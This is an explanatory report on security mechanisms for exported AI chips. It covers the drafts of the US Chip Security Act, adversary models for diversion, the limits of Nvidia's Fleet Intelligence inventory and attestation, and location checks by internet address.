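# Security mechanisms for AI chips: software, firmware, silicon and physical protection compared

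## Chip security mechanisms and what the law asks of them

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that companies such as Nvidia design to train and run AI models. The term includes the chip's memory and package. A chip security mechanism is any software, firmware, hardware or physical measure that verifies or protects an accelerator's location, identity, configuration or use. Most interest in these mechanisms comes from export control. The United States requires a licence to ship its most capable accelerators to certain countries, including China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, decides who gets one.

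An export licence names a destination and a user, but after delivery neither the chip's maker nor BIS can see whether the chip stays there. An accelerator doesn't need to contact its maker to work, so it runs just as well in another country if it has power, cooling and the right driver. The exporting state relies on paperwork, the buyer's assurances and occasional visits by officials. Smugglers prepare for these visits. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes an American prosecution in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove labels and then reattached them. An inspector who only counted boxes and read labels might have found nothing wrong.

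Diversion means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its authorisation does not allow. Nobody has a count of diverted accelerators. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The width of that range mostly reflects how little is known. Prosecutions give firmer and far smaller numbers. The Washington Examiner reports one case involving 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million, but that comes to about $283,000 per chip, which is closer to the price of a full server.

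### The layers of an installed accelerator

Where a security mechanism can be useful depends on who controls each part of the machine after the sale. The outermost layer is the data centre, a building with locks, power, cooling and network connections. Its operator decides who enters and whether any message leaves the site. The servers inside commonly hold eight accelerators each, alongside ordinary processors and a small management computer that can restart the machine remotely. After delivery, the owner can open a server, swap its parts and reinstall everything on its disks.

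Each accelerator sits on a circuit board with its power regulators, its connectors and usually a memory chip that stores its firmware. The owner has physical access to the board and can probe its wiring or move it to another machine. The board also holds the package, a sealed unit in which the manufacturer has bonded the processor to stacks of fast memory. Opening a package without ruining it takes a laboratory. The processor itself is the die, a piece of silicon whose circuits the maker cannot change after manufacture. An owner could alter them only with specialised tools, one chip at a time. A small area of the die usually holds the root of trust, which contains the keys and the first code to run. Everything else relies on the root of trust, and no higher layer can check it. The maker writes its code into permanent memory and sets its keys before the chip leaves the factory.

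The remaining layers are code, described here from the chip outward. Firmware is low-level code that starts and controls the chip beneath the operating system and driver. The owner chooses when to install a new version but cannot write one, because the chip accepts only firmware signed by its maker. The driver is the program through which the server's operating system passes work to the chip. The maker also writes the driver, but a determined owner can modify it because it runs on the owner's processor under the owner's operating system. Everything above the driver (model code, scheduling, monitoring) belongs to the owner or to a tenant who rents the machine.

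After the sale, the maker controls only the root of trust and the firmware, and even that control is limited. It can refuse to sign code, but it cannot make an owner install the code it has signed or connect the chip to a network. The exporting state controls no layer, so it has to work through the maker, put legal pressure on the owner, or send someone to the site.

### Keys, signatures and what builds on them

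Most of the mechanisms rely on a few ideas from computer security, and a phone used for banking uses all of these ideas.

A key is a long number that a device uses to prove its identity or keep data secret. The most important keys here come in pairs. The private key should never leave the device, while the public key can be shared with anyone. Today's computers could not work out the private key from the public one in any practical amount of time. When a bank customer sets up passwordless login, the customer's phone creates a pair, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the bank. An AI chip gets its pair at the factory, and the manufacturer certifies the public key. Anyone who extracts the private key can impersonate the chip, so where the chip stores it matters a great deal.

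A digital signature is a number that a device computes from a message and its private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this exact message. If even one character changes, the check fails. When a customer logs in to a bank by phone, the bank sends the phone a new random number to sign, so a thief can't log in by replaying an earlier signature. A valid signature shows who signed the message but not whether the message is true, so an attacker who controls the phone can make it sign a false location.

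Secure boot is a start-up process in which each piece of code runs only after the previous piece has verified its signature. The chain begins with the permanent code in the root of trust. A phone with secure boot will therefore not start an altered operating system. However, an old version of the code with a known flaw still carries a valid signature, so the chip will accept it until the maker finds a way to revoke it.

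In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement identifying itself and the firmware and settings it runs. A remote party or server, called the verifier, compares the statement with known good values. Some banking apps request such a statement and will not open on a phone whose owner has replaced the operating system. A verifier can use the same method to check that a particular accelerator runs unmodified firmware, but a standard attestation does not include the chip's location.

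A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps code and data isolated from the machine's owner and operating system. Many phones check fingerprints in one, so a banking app receives only the result of the match. Recent data-centre accelerators also offer these environments. They can help enforce export controls by protecting a monitoring program from an owner who wants to tamper with it, but they can also make enforcement harder by hiding a customer's work from everyone else.

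### What the Chip Security Act counts as a mechanism

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of security mechanism for accelerators exported from the United States. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and its drafters have rewritten it several times since. Since July 2025, its definition of a chip security mechanism has covered "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism".

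These four classes correspond to the layers above. Software-enabled mechanisms, such as a program that reports serial numbers to a central register, run on the server, in or above the driver. Firmware-enabled mechanisms are code that the chip's maker signs and the chip runs. Hardware-enabled mechanisms depend on circuits or keys in the silicon, and physical mechanisms are seals, enclosures and in-person inspections. Real designs mix the classes. For instance, a chip that answers a timing request needs firmware to send the reply and a hardware key to sign it.

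The drafts also list what the Secretary of Commerce may accept:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company that it can account for all its chips, provided it keeps continuous and secure control of them;
- ping-based location verification, which bounds a chip's distance from a trusted server at a known place (a landmark server) by timing the chip's signed reply;
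- other mechanisms that the Secretary finds can give significant confidence.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes the options as on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. One of these is enough, and Commerce decides which, so an exporter could comply without adding any technology to the chip. "Attestation" in the Act means a company's assurance about its inventory, which can be wrong even when given in good faith. In the engineering literature, remote attestation is a statement that a chip signs.

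### How the text changed between 2025 and 2026

The July 2025 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), is a marked-up copy that shows much of the original wording beside the replacement. In August, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) recast it as an addition to that year's defence bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to the *Chip Security Act* page on FastDemocracy, an online bill tracker. Rehman, a critic who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes that version's main clauses in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). On 28 June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a longer text for the new defence authorisation bill.

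| Text | What the mechanism must establish | First requirement, after enactment | Duty to report | Further mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of May 2025 | Location | 180 days | Licence holders, on credible information of diversion or tampering | Study within one year; Secretary must then require what it identifies |
| Drafts of July and August 2025 | Location | One year | As in May 2025, but within one year | Study within two years; Secretary must then require what it identifies |
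| Committee version, March 2026 | Whether illegal diversion to a destination of concern has occurred | One year | Final rule must include a duty to report failures to confirm | Study within two years; Secretary may then act |
| Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 | As in March 2026 | One year, after a report at 210 days and a proposed rule at 270 | Final rule may include that duty | Study within two years, then yearly for three; Secretary may then act |

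The change in the second column matters most to designers. The 2025 drafts required a mechanism to permit verification of a chip's location. The 2026 texts require it to enable reliable verification of whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country the Secretary names. This is easier to prove. A mechanism that shows only that the chip is outside all destinations of concern would meet the standard, even if the chip had moved from its licensed site to an unknown user in another permitted country, which is a diversion under its licence. For ping-based verification, locating the chip to within a circle several hundred kilometres wide may therefore be enough, as long as no part of the circle touches a destination of concern.

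The reporting duty has become stricter since 2025, but it could also become optional. Huizenga's August 2025 draft requires a licence holder to report after obtaining credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or has been tampered with. An owner who avoids looking for such information may never have to report. Under the 2026 wording, a report is required when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after reasonable time to check or repair it, even if there is no evidence of diversion. The committee text has a final rule that "includes" this duty, but Huizenga's June 2026 amendment changes this to "may include", which could leave the strongest part of the scheme to the Commerce Secretary's discretion.

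All the drafts define the products they cover using Export Control Classification Numbers, the codes on the American list of controlled goods. The 2025 drafts cover chips under 3A090 and 3A001.z and computers under 4A090 and 4A003.z. The June 2026 amendment keeps 3A090 and 4A090, adds 5A002.z and related entries, and also covers functionally equivalent items. It excludes central processing units, network switches and anything that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, and it does not apply to chips inside the United States. The Secretary may also set different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so one accelerator model might have to meet several specifications.

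Accelerators already in service abroad are a harder case. The requirement applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Read literally, it does not cover an accelerator that arrived before the rule and has stayed with the same user, until that accelerator changes hands or leaves the country. A separate clause lets the Secretary verify the location and ownership of chips already abroad, and keep a record of each chip's location and end user. Commerce could therefore ask about these chips, but its power to order a retrofit under this text looks doubtful. Rehman objects that the record is optional. The complaint is fair, because an audit has little to compare its findings with unless there is a list of which chips should be where.

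Requirements for further mechanisms may come later, if at all. The original bill told Commerce to study ways of verifying a chip's workload and of modifying the functions of illicitly acquired chips. The August 2025 draft omits both subjects, though both texts leave room for other methods. That draft also mistakenly set the deadline for reporting the study's results a year before the deadline for the study itself. The June 2026 amendment corrects this and adds a yearly repeat. The Secretary must examine anti-tampering methods, their cost, their effect on performance, any new vulnerabilities they introduce, and what it would cost an adversary to defeat them at scale. If the Act became law in December 2026, Commerce's first report to Congress would be due around July 2027 and its final rule by December 2027. The study would follow by December 2028, and a requirement based on it might not come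 until December 2030. Rehman blames industry pressure for the longer periods. That is a guess, though Huizenga credited "industry feedback" and the administration's technical help in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

The provision on kill switches is almost the same in the 2025 drafts and the June 2026 amendment. A kill switch lets somebody disable a chip remotely, while geofencing makes a chip refuse to work outside a set area. Under these texts, nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, and both are listed as examples. This will reassure buyers who fear hidden backdoors only up to a point, because the clause limits what the Act requires without banning such mechanisms, and the amendment expressly preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. A firmware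 licence that disables a chip when the licence expires would probably fall under the same description, so an agency that wanted to require one would need some other legal basis.

The 2025 version of a neighbouring clause ruled out any duty to mandate a "hardware-based location verification mechanism". The June 2026 version covers only a location mechanism that "requires physical changes to hardware", so Commerce could mandate a location check that uses a key already in the die. The first requirement must also use techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. Together, these provisions favour software, firmware and inspection for the first requirement and leave new silicon to the later study.

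Whether the mandates are feasible is disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said in technical discussions that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so this is one politician's recollection. Nvidia's conduct is better evidence. At the end of November it announced that computing-rental firms outside the United States must adopt Fleet Intelligence, its software for tracking the location of processors. This makes it hard to argue that no tracking is possible, but it does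 not show that the tracking works against an owner who tries to defeat it.

### Status on 4 December 2026

The Act was not law on that date. The House had passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*), while the Senate was deadlocked over whether to begin debate. By November the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act, but the administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reporter Maggie Eastland then wrote that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the final package with minimal changes, and that Senator Tim Scott had given the last outstanding approval on 3 December. Negotiators had not yet released the package, which both chambers still had to pass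 and the president had to sign, though Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century.

Until the final text appears, the June 2026 amendment is only a guide to its likely form. Four points are worth checking in the final text: whether the duty to report is mandatory, whether the standard is location or only the absence of diversion to an embargoed country, how the hardware clause is worded, and whether the waiver survives. The waiver in the June text lets the Secretary, on 30 days' notice to Congress, suspend any requirement that unduly burdens American competitiveness and conflicts with national security interests, if ordinary export controls have failed to deal with foreign rivals' chips.

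Whatever the wording, exporters and chip makers would do most of the checking, and they have a commercial interest in the result. For the committee version, the Congressional Budget Office expected BIS to need the equivalent of ten additional full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million over 2026–2031, to write the rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. That is too few people to also visit data centres around the world for daily verification.

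## Deciding what must be proved and against whom

A usable requirement for a chip security mechanism specifies the claim to be proved, the adversary who wants to fake the proof, and the error rates the regulator will accept. The choice between software, firmware, silicon and seals comes afterwards, because a mechanism that works well for one claim can be useless for another. The 2026 drafts of the Chip Security Act specify the claim (the chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern) but leave the Commerce Department to define the adversary and the error rates.

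### Six claims about a chip

| Claim | Typical evidence | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|
| Which chip this is | A signature from a key unique to the chip | Detect a swapped or missing chip |
| Which country it is in | Timed replies to landmark servers, or a visit | Detect diversion |
| What firmware it runs | Remote attestation | Detect altered or outdated code (secure boot also prevents some of it) |
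| How much it has computed | Signed counts of operations | Detect undeclared large training runs |
| Whether it has a licence to run | A digital licence that expires unless someone renews it | Prevent use after a breach |
| Whether anyone has opened it | Seals, or sensors that erase keys | Detect with seals, prevent with sensors |

A regulator who wants proof of location also needs proof of identity and, to some degree, of physical integrity. A timed reply shows that some chip is near the landmark server, but the verifier needs a signature on the reply to tell which one. That signature is reliable only if nobody has opened the chip and copied its key.

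None of the six claims covers who uses the chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) separates verifying a chip's location from verifying its user and its use. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, points out that a GPU in Singapore could be running regional cloud services for an American company, or it could be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Checking all six claims could give the same results in both cases. This is a sound reason to add customer checks, but it is still worth finding chips that have physically gone to China.

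For each claim, the regulator must also decide whether to learn of a breach or to stop one. An inspector who finds a broken seal knows somebody has been inside, but the chip keeps working. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) contrasts this with tamper response, in which an intrusion triggers deletion of the chip's secrets or even destruction of the chip.

Detection helps only if somebody acts on it, so Avellar wants follow-up investigations wherever there is reason to suspect a violation. Prevention is appealing once a chip is in a country where American officials cannot collect it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) argues for a switch inside the chip partly as a defence against theft and diversion. However, false alarms are more serious in a prevention scheme, because they stop an honest customer's machines rather than prompting a phone call or a visit.

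For exports in the next few years, detection looks like a better aim than prevention. The Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, and enforcement has never depended on stopping every smuggler. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote a study of location methods at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise said that complete prevention is impossible and that the goal is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings.

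### Three adversarial settings

How strong a mechanism must be depends on how much an attacker will spend and how much they fear discovery. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses these two factors to distinguish three contexts. The report uses "adversary" to mean anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including a company that only wants to avoid a regulation.

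In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery, according to the definitions quoted in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). A large cloud company that depends on American suppliers would be a typical case. One of its engineers might switch off a reporting program that slows down a job, but the company won't pay a laboratory to open chips, because that would risk its supply of accelerators for a trivial gain. Security features that commercial chips already have, such as secure boot and remote attestation, should be enough here if the owner installs updates and somebody audits the records.

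In a covertly adversarial context, the attacker will spend substantial sums but wants to avoid getting caught. This could be a licence holder who sells part of a shipment and hopes to receive the next one. He can rewrite the driver, open servers and hire specialists, as long as nobody notices. Evidence of tampering is therefore a defence against him, provided someone inspects the hardware. CNAS considers tamper-evident chips potentially sufficient where officials can do so occasionally.

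In an openly adversarial context, the attacker spends very large sums and doesn't care who finds out. The clearest example is a government that has seized a data centre. Seals that reveal tampering are useless against such an attacker, so the chip has to protect itself by erasing its keys or refusing to run. CNAS proposes hardening later generations of chips towards full "tamper-proofing". Commercial security features do not yet offer this level of protection, since their designers typically did not plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

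The covert case has a simple piece of theory behind it. The LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* takes it from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: cheating does not pay when

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain. Suppose that a diverted chip brings a profit of $10,000, an invented figure. An operator who diverts 1,000 chips gains $10 million. If discovery would cost him $100 million in fines and lost supply, any probability of detection above 10% should deter him.

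Some buyers don't fit neatly into any of the three settings. A shell company set up for a single shipment has a smuggler's budget but may have only $1 million to lose. By the same arithmetic, even certain detection would not deter it from a gain of $10 million, so a better seal won't help, and the company can be as indifferent to detection as an open adversary. For buyers like this, a regulator has to raise *C* before the export, for instance through a deposit or a guarantee from a larger firm, or refuse the licence.

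The setting can also change during a diversion. The operator of the licensed data centre has a reputation to protect, but once the chips reach a laboratory in China, their new owner has little reason to hide any damage to them. A mechanism for detecting diversion can allow for this by treating a missing reply as a failure. The smuggler then has to keep producing valid replies for every missing chip, which he cannot do using a chip that has destroyed its own keys.

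### An attacker who owns the machine

Most data-centre security is designed to stop a different attacker. A bank that rents accelerators worries about hackers who break in over the network and about other tenants on the same machines, but treats the data centre's operator as a business partner. Even trusted execution environments don't reliably withstand an operator who physically attacks the hardware. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that users of current environments have to trust the manufacturer and trust that people with physical access will not attack.

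Under export control, the suspect controls the building where the chips are kept. He can spend months on an attack, practise on spare chips, disconnect the network at will and probe the circuit board. Intrusion alarms won't catch him, because he is authorised to be there. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that such an adversary might be able to extract the key with which a chip identifies itself. A computer in the data centre could then use the key to impersonate the chip while the chip was used abroad. They propose identifying each GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead, and report up to 100% accuracy in re-identifying GPUs. Their tests were small, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would distinguish 10,000 chips of the same model.

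Any mechanism will probably fail against somebody with one chip, a good laboratory and enough time. What matters is whether the attack gets cheaper when repeated. Say an attacker pays *F* once to develop an attack and *v* to apply it to each chip, and gains *g* per chip. Diverting *n* chips then pays only if

*n* × (*g* − *v*) > *F*

With the same hypothetical profit of $10,000 per chip, a software attack that costs $5 million to develop and $10 per chip to apply pays off after about 500 chips. A laboratory attack that costs $12,000 per chip loses $2,000 on every chip. A designer with a limited budget should therefore fix the software flaw first, even though the laboratory attack sounds more alarming.

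*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly considers it economically implausible for even highly capable actors to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. Protection is sufficient against weaker attackers if circumvention costs more than compliance, and against the strongest if an attack leaves detectable evidence. The paper considers states in the supply chain a more serious threat, because a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacture would spread through a whole production run. Shared keys would create a similar weakness, because an attacker who extracted one from a single chip could impersonate every other chip that used it. A requirement should therefore specify a separate key for each chip and state whether the maker is assumed to be trustworthy.

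A few lost chips also matter little to national security. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, equal to one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers as of early 2026. By that measure, 10,000 chips are roughly 2 to 4% of one such supercomputer.

### CSET's four criteria

Feldgoise and his co-authors, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, require a location method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner's interview names the criteria without defining them, but in ordinary engineering use they come to roughly this:

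- Verifiable: somebody other than the owner can check the evidence. Ping-based verification passes because the landmark server does the timing. A company's bare statement that it still has all its chips fails.
- Accurate: the answer is correct and precise enough for the claim. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes timing as much less precise than GPS but good enough for export control. Looking up an internet address fails. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) describes how the security firm Lava found 32 restricted Nvidia chips behind Chinese addresses. Lava itself cautioned that a proxy could route traffic through China while the hardware sat elsewhere.
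- Secure: the answer holds up against an owner who wants to fake it. An inspector passes if he chooses the servers himself and tests the chips with his own equipment. A video tour fails, since the owner could stage it or, as Avellar warns, use AI to generate the footage.
- Repeatable: the check can run again throughout the chip's life. A server can time a chip every day. A background check on the buyer fails because, in Avellar's account, it works before export but not as continuous monitoring.

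CSET compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Only physical inspection and ping-based verification (a form of geolocation) met all four of its criteria, and ping-based verification was more cost-effective in CSET's simulations. CSET wants BIS to accept any method that meets all four criteria. Its proposal is stricter than the Act, which would let Commerce accept a company's periodic statements.

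Whether a method meets the criteria depends on its implementation. For example, a physical inspection is not secure if dummy servers can fool the inspectors. A method that fails one criterion can still be a useful supplement. Avellar argues that even a mechanism that can be evaded is useful if it makes evasion more expensive.

### The running example: 10,000 accelerators

The example is a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 accelerators, exported from the United States to one data centre in a Southeast Asian country that is not itself a destination of concern. The fleet fills 1,250 servers, with eight accelerators in each. The operator, a cloud company, holds the licence and rents out computing time. All the chips are installed and running when the checks begin, so the example leaves out shipping and storage, when timing methods reveal little.

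The setting is realistic, since C4ADS (2026), an American research group, lists transshipment through Southeast Asia among the active routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China. The size also has a precedent. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months.

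The amount of diversion to expect is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 accelerator, were smuggled to China through 2025. Nvidia cites recent court cases, in which it puts diversion at "less than one half of one percent", according to The Vanguard USA, but court cases include only smugglers who were caught. Even if the share were right, it would be a poor predictor of losses from a single fleet. Half of one percent of a 10,000-chip fleet is 50 chips, but the Russian case suggests that chips are diverted in bulk, with many fleets losing none and a few losing thousands.

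The targets therefore concentrate on bulk losses. If 100 or more chips are missing, the mechanism must flag at least 90% of them. This is harder than detecting that some are missing. When 100 chips are missing, an inspector who checks for 300 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of discovering at least one loss, but would find only three on average and could not identify the rest.

The time limit is 14 days from a chip's removal. At the rate in the Russian case, about 44 chips a day, some 600 would be gone by then. A shorter limit would reduce that number, but it would also flag many chips that were only awaiting repair. The operator therefore has the first seven days to find or fix a chip that has stopped reporting before it triggers an alarm.

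False alarms may not exceed 12 a year for the whole fleet. With one check per chip per day, that is 12 alarms in 3.65 million checks, so an alarm must require more than one failed check. The limit depends more on staffing than on technology, because a hundred such fleets would produce up to 1,200 false alarms a year, or 120 for each of the ten extra BIS staff in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate.

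| Part of the requirement | Value for the example |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Each of the 10,000 listed chips is outside every destination of concern |
| Supporting claims | Each reply comes from the listed chip, running approved firmware |
| Aim | Detect diversion; never disable a chip |
| Adversary | The operator, acting covertly, with full physical access and up to $10 million to spend |
| Trusted parties | The chip's maker and the verifier |
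| Missing chips flagged | At least 90%, whenever 100 or more are missing |
| Time to notice | 14 days from removal, including 7 for repair |
| False alarms | At most 12 a year for the fleet |
| Data | No models, training data or details of customers' work |

The $10 million is the total profit on 1,000 diverted chips at the invented price. The last row is included because a location check does not need such data. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Act, makes the same point in defending ping-based software, which would only confirm a chip's approximate region. A regulator who also wanted to know how much the chips had computed would have to add that claim openly, with its own adversary and error rates.

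## Software that reports a chip's identity and place

The cheapest option is a host agent, a program on the server's ordinary processor that reads details of the accelerators in the same machine and sends them to a central service. Data centres already use such programs to find overheated or failing chips. A regulator would use the same data as an inventory, to see which serial numbers still appear in the reports and which network addresses the reports come from.

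Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the main example, because Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to run it. In December 2025 Nvidia presented it as opt-in maintenance software that tracks power use, temperature and errors, and said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. TRT World reported that month that Nvidia had privately demonstrated an optional update with a purpose closer to export control than maintenance, which would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia opened the service to all its data-centre customers in May 2026, free of charge.

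### From installation to the verifier's record

A server in the example fleet has eight accelerators and reports to Nvidia in six steps. The verifier has to trust the server's owner at nearly all of them.

1. An administrator installs the agent, either from a Linux package or through Kubernetes, a common system for managing many servers at once. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* asks for full administrator rights, a recent enough driver and Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), Nvidia's monitoring software. The verifier must trust the owner to install the agent on every server and to leave its code alone. Nvidia publishes the source, so a skilled owner could build a version that sends different values.
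2. The administrator enrols the server with a token from Nvidia's web portal. The same command can add a "compute zone", as Nvidia's *Usage* explains, which is a label for the data centre or region. The owner types this label. The token links the server to a customer account, but it shows nothing about where the server is.
3. The agent reads the accelerators' details. In Nvidia's *Architecture*, the data pass from the GPU through the driver, a management library and DCGM before they reach the agent. All of this code runs on the owner's processor, and by the end of the chain a serial number is only text. The agent can also run in a virtual machine, where the owner's software controls which hardware the operating system sees.
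4. On newer chips, the agent also requests signed evidence of the chip's identity and firmware. Here the verifier doesn't need to trust the owner, because he cannot produce the chip's signature himself. However, the signature does not cover the network address or the compute zone.
5. The agent sends its data to Nvidia's cloud service. The default settings in Nvidia's *Configuration* send health data every minute, the inventory every hour and signed evidence once a day. The owner can change these intervals, switch off the inventory or the signed evidence, leave out machine details, or route everything through a proxy, an intermediate server whose address replaces the original one. Most of these settings have ordinary uses, but they mean that the verifier depends on the owner for a complete report and an honest route.
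6. Nvidia's service records the server, which appears in the customer's dashboard one to five minutes after the agent starts, according to Nvidia's *Inventory*. The customer can download a list that shows when each server enrolled and when it left, and Nvidia's *Get inventory report* describes a version with a digital signature. That signature shows that the list came from Nvidia's service and that nobody has edited it since. If the owner falsified a serial number in step 3, the signed list will contain the false number.

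According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent collects each GPU's serial number, unique identifier and firmware version, the server's private and public internet addresses, and the serial numbers of its disks. Nvidia says it collects the GPU serial number to track warranties, returns and inventory. None of the machine details listed is a measurement of physical location.

An inventory lists only the chips that someone has enrolled. If the operator of the example fleet enrols 9,900 accelerators and sells the other 100, the dashboard will show 9,900 healthy chips and no alarm. The verifier therefore needs its own list of all 10,000 serial numbers, taken from shipping records rather than from the operator. It also needs to control how long the inventory keeps its records. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default of 365 days, which the customer can change.

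### How far the chip's signature reaches

The signed evidence is a form of remote attestation. According to Nvidia's May 2026 announcement, the agent collects the evidence from the chip, and Nvidia's attestation service checks it and returns a pass or a fail. A verifier should also check that the signing key matches the reported serial number. Otherwise, a genuine signature from one chip could be submitted with another chip's serial number.

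Fleet Intelligence supports this check only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two latest generations. The software also runs on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and version 1.4 added Ampere and Ada Lovelace, also older than Blackwell, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. For these three older generations, the owner's computer supplies the identity in the record as an unsigned number. This seriously limits a retrofit, because many of the accelerators already in service abroad are from these generations.

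A valid signature doesn't show that a chip has stayed where it was, even if the chip is new. An accelerator moved to China can still sign its identity and firmware correctly, and its new user can relay the evidence through a computer in the licensed data centre, so the next day's check would pass.

### What Nvidia has documented and what it has claimed

Nvidia documents the inventory and the signed identity well but provides much less support for its claims about location. In December 2025, an Nvidia official described estimating a chip's location from communication delays. Reuters compared the estimate's precision to that of ordinary internet geolocation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Infobae reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether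 it would work against smuggling.

The May 2026 announcement doesn't mention timing. It describes compute zones as groups of machines in the same physical or cloud location. Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging* tells customers they may use these groups as they see fit. The location Nvidia documents is therefore the owner's label, with a public internet address beside it. Nvidia may run a timing check on its servers without publishing the method, but an agency shouldn't approve a location check it cannot examine.

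The requirement to use the software came in two stages. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region had to enrol before they could become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. This gives Nvidia leverage over a company like the operator of the example fleet, which could lose far more by being dropped than it gained from selling a few hundred accelerators.

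In the second stage, announced on 30 November, some cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing must use Fleet Intelligence so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery. It gave no start date and did not say how an audit would check location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. Until it does, the promised visits look like a stronger safeguard than the software.

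Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about ten times as many as in the example fleet. This shows that the software works at scale, but it is little evidence that the software catches smugglers. Customers had joined voluntarily until shortly before the announcement, so most of these GPUs probably belong to operators with nothing to hide. The number of GPUs that sign their identity and the number in countries on known smuggling routes would be more useful figures.

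It is also unclear who receives the location data. Tom's Hardware writes that Nvidia does not automatically receive it from every customer using the software, but under the default settings each enrolled server sends its public address to a service that Nvidia runs. Both can be true if customers change the settings or if their contracts restrict what Nvidia may look at. A regulator who plans to rely on the data should get the terms of Nvidia's access in writing.

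### Location by internet address

Every connection to an internet service comes from a numerical IP address. Regional registries allocate blocks of these addresses to network operators, and commercial databases match each block to a country and often a city. Looking up an address costs almost nothing and needs no cooperation from the chip. The country is usually right for a server with a direct connection. But the address belongs to the connection, not the chip, so a proxy or virtual private network can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

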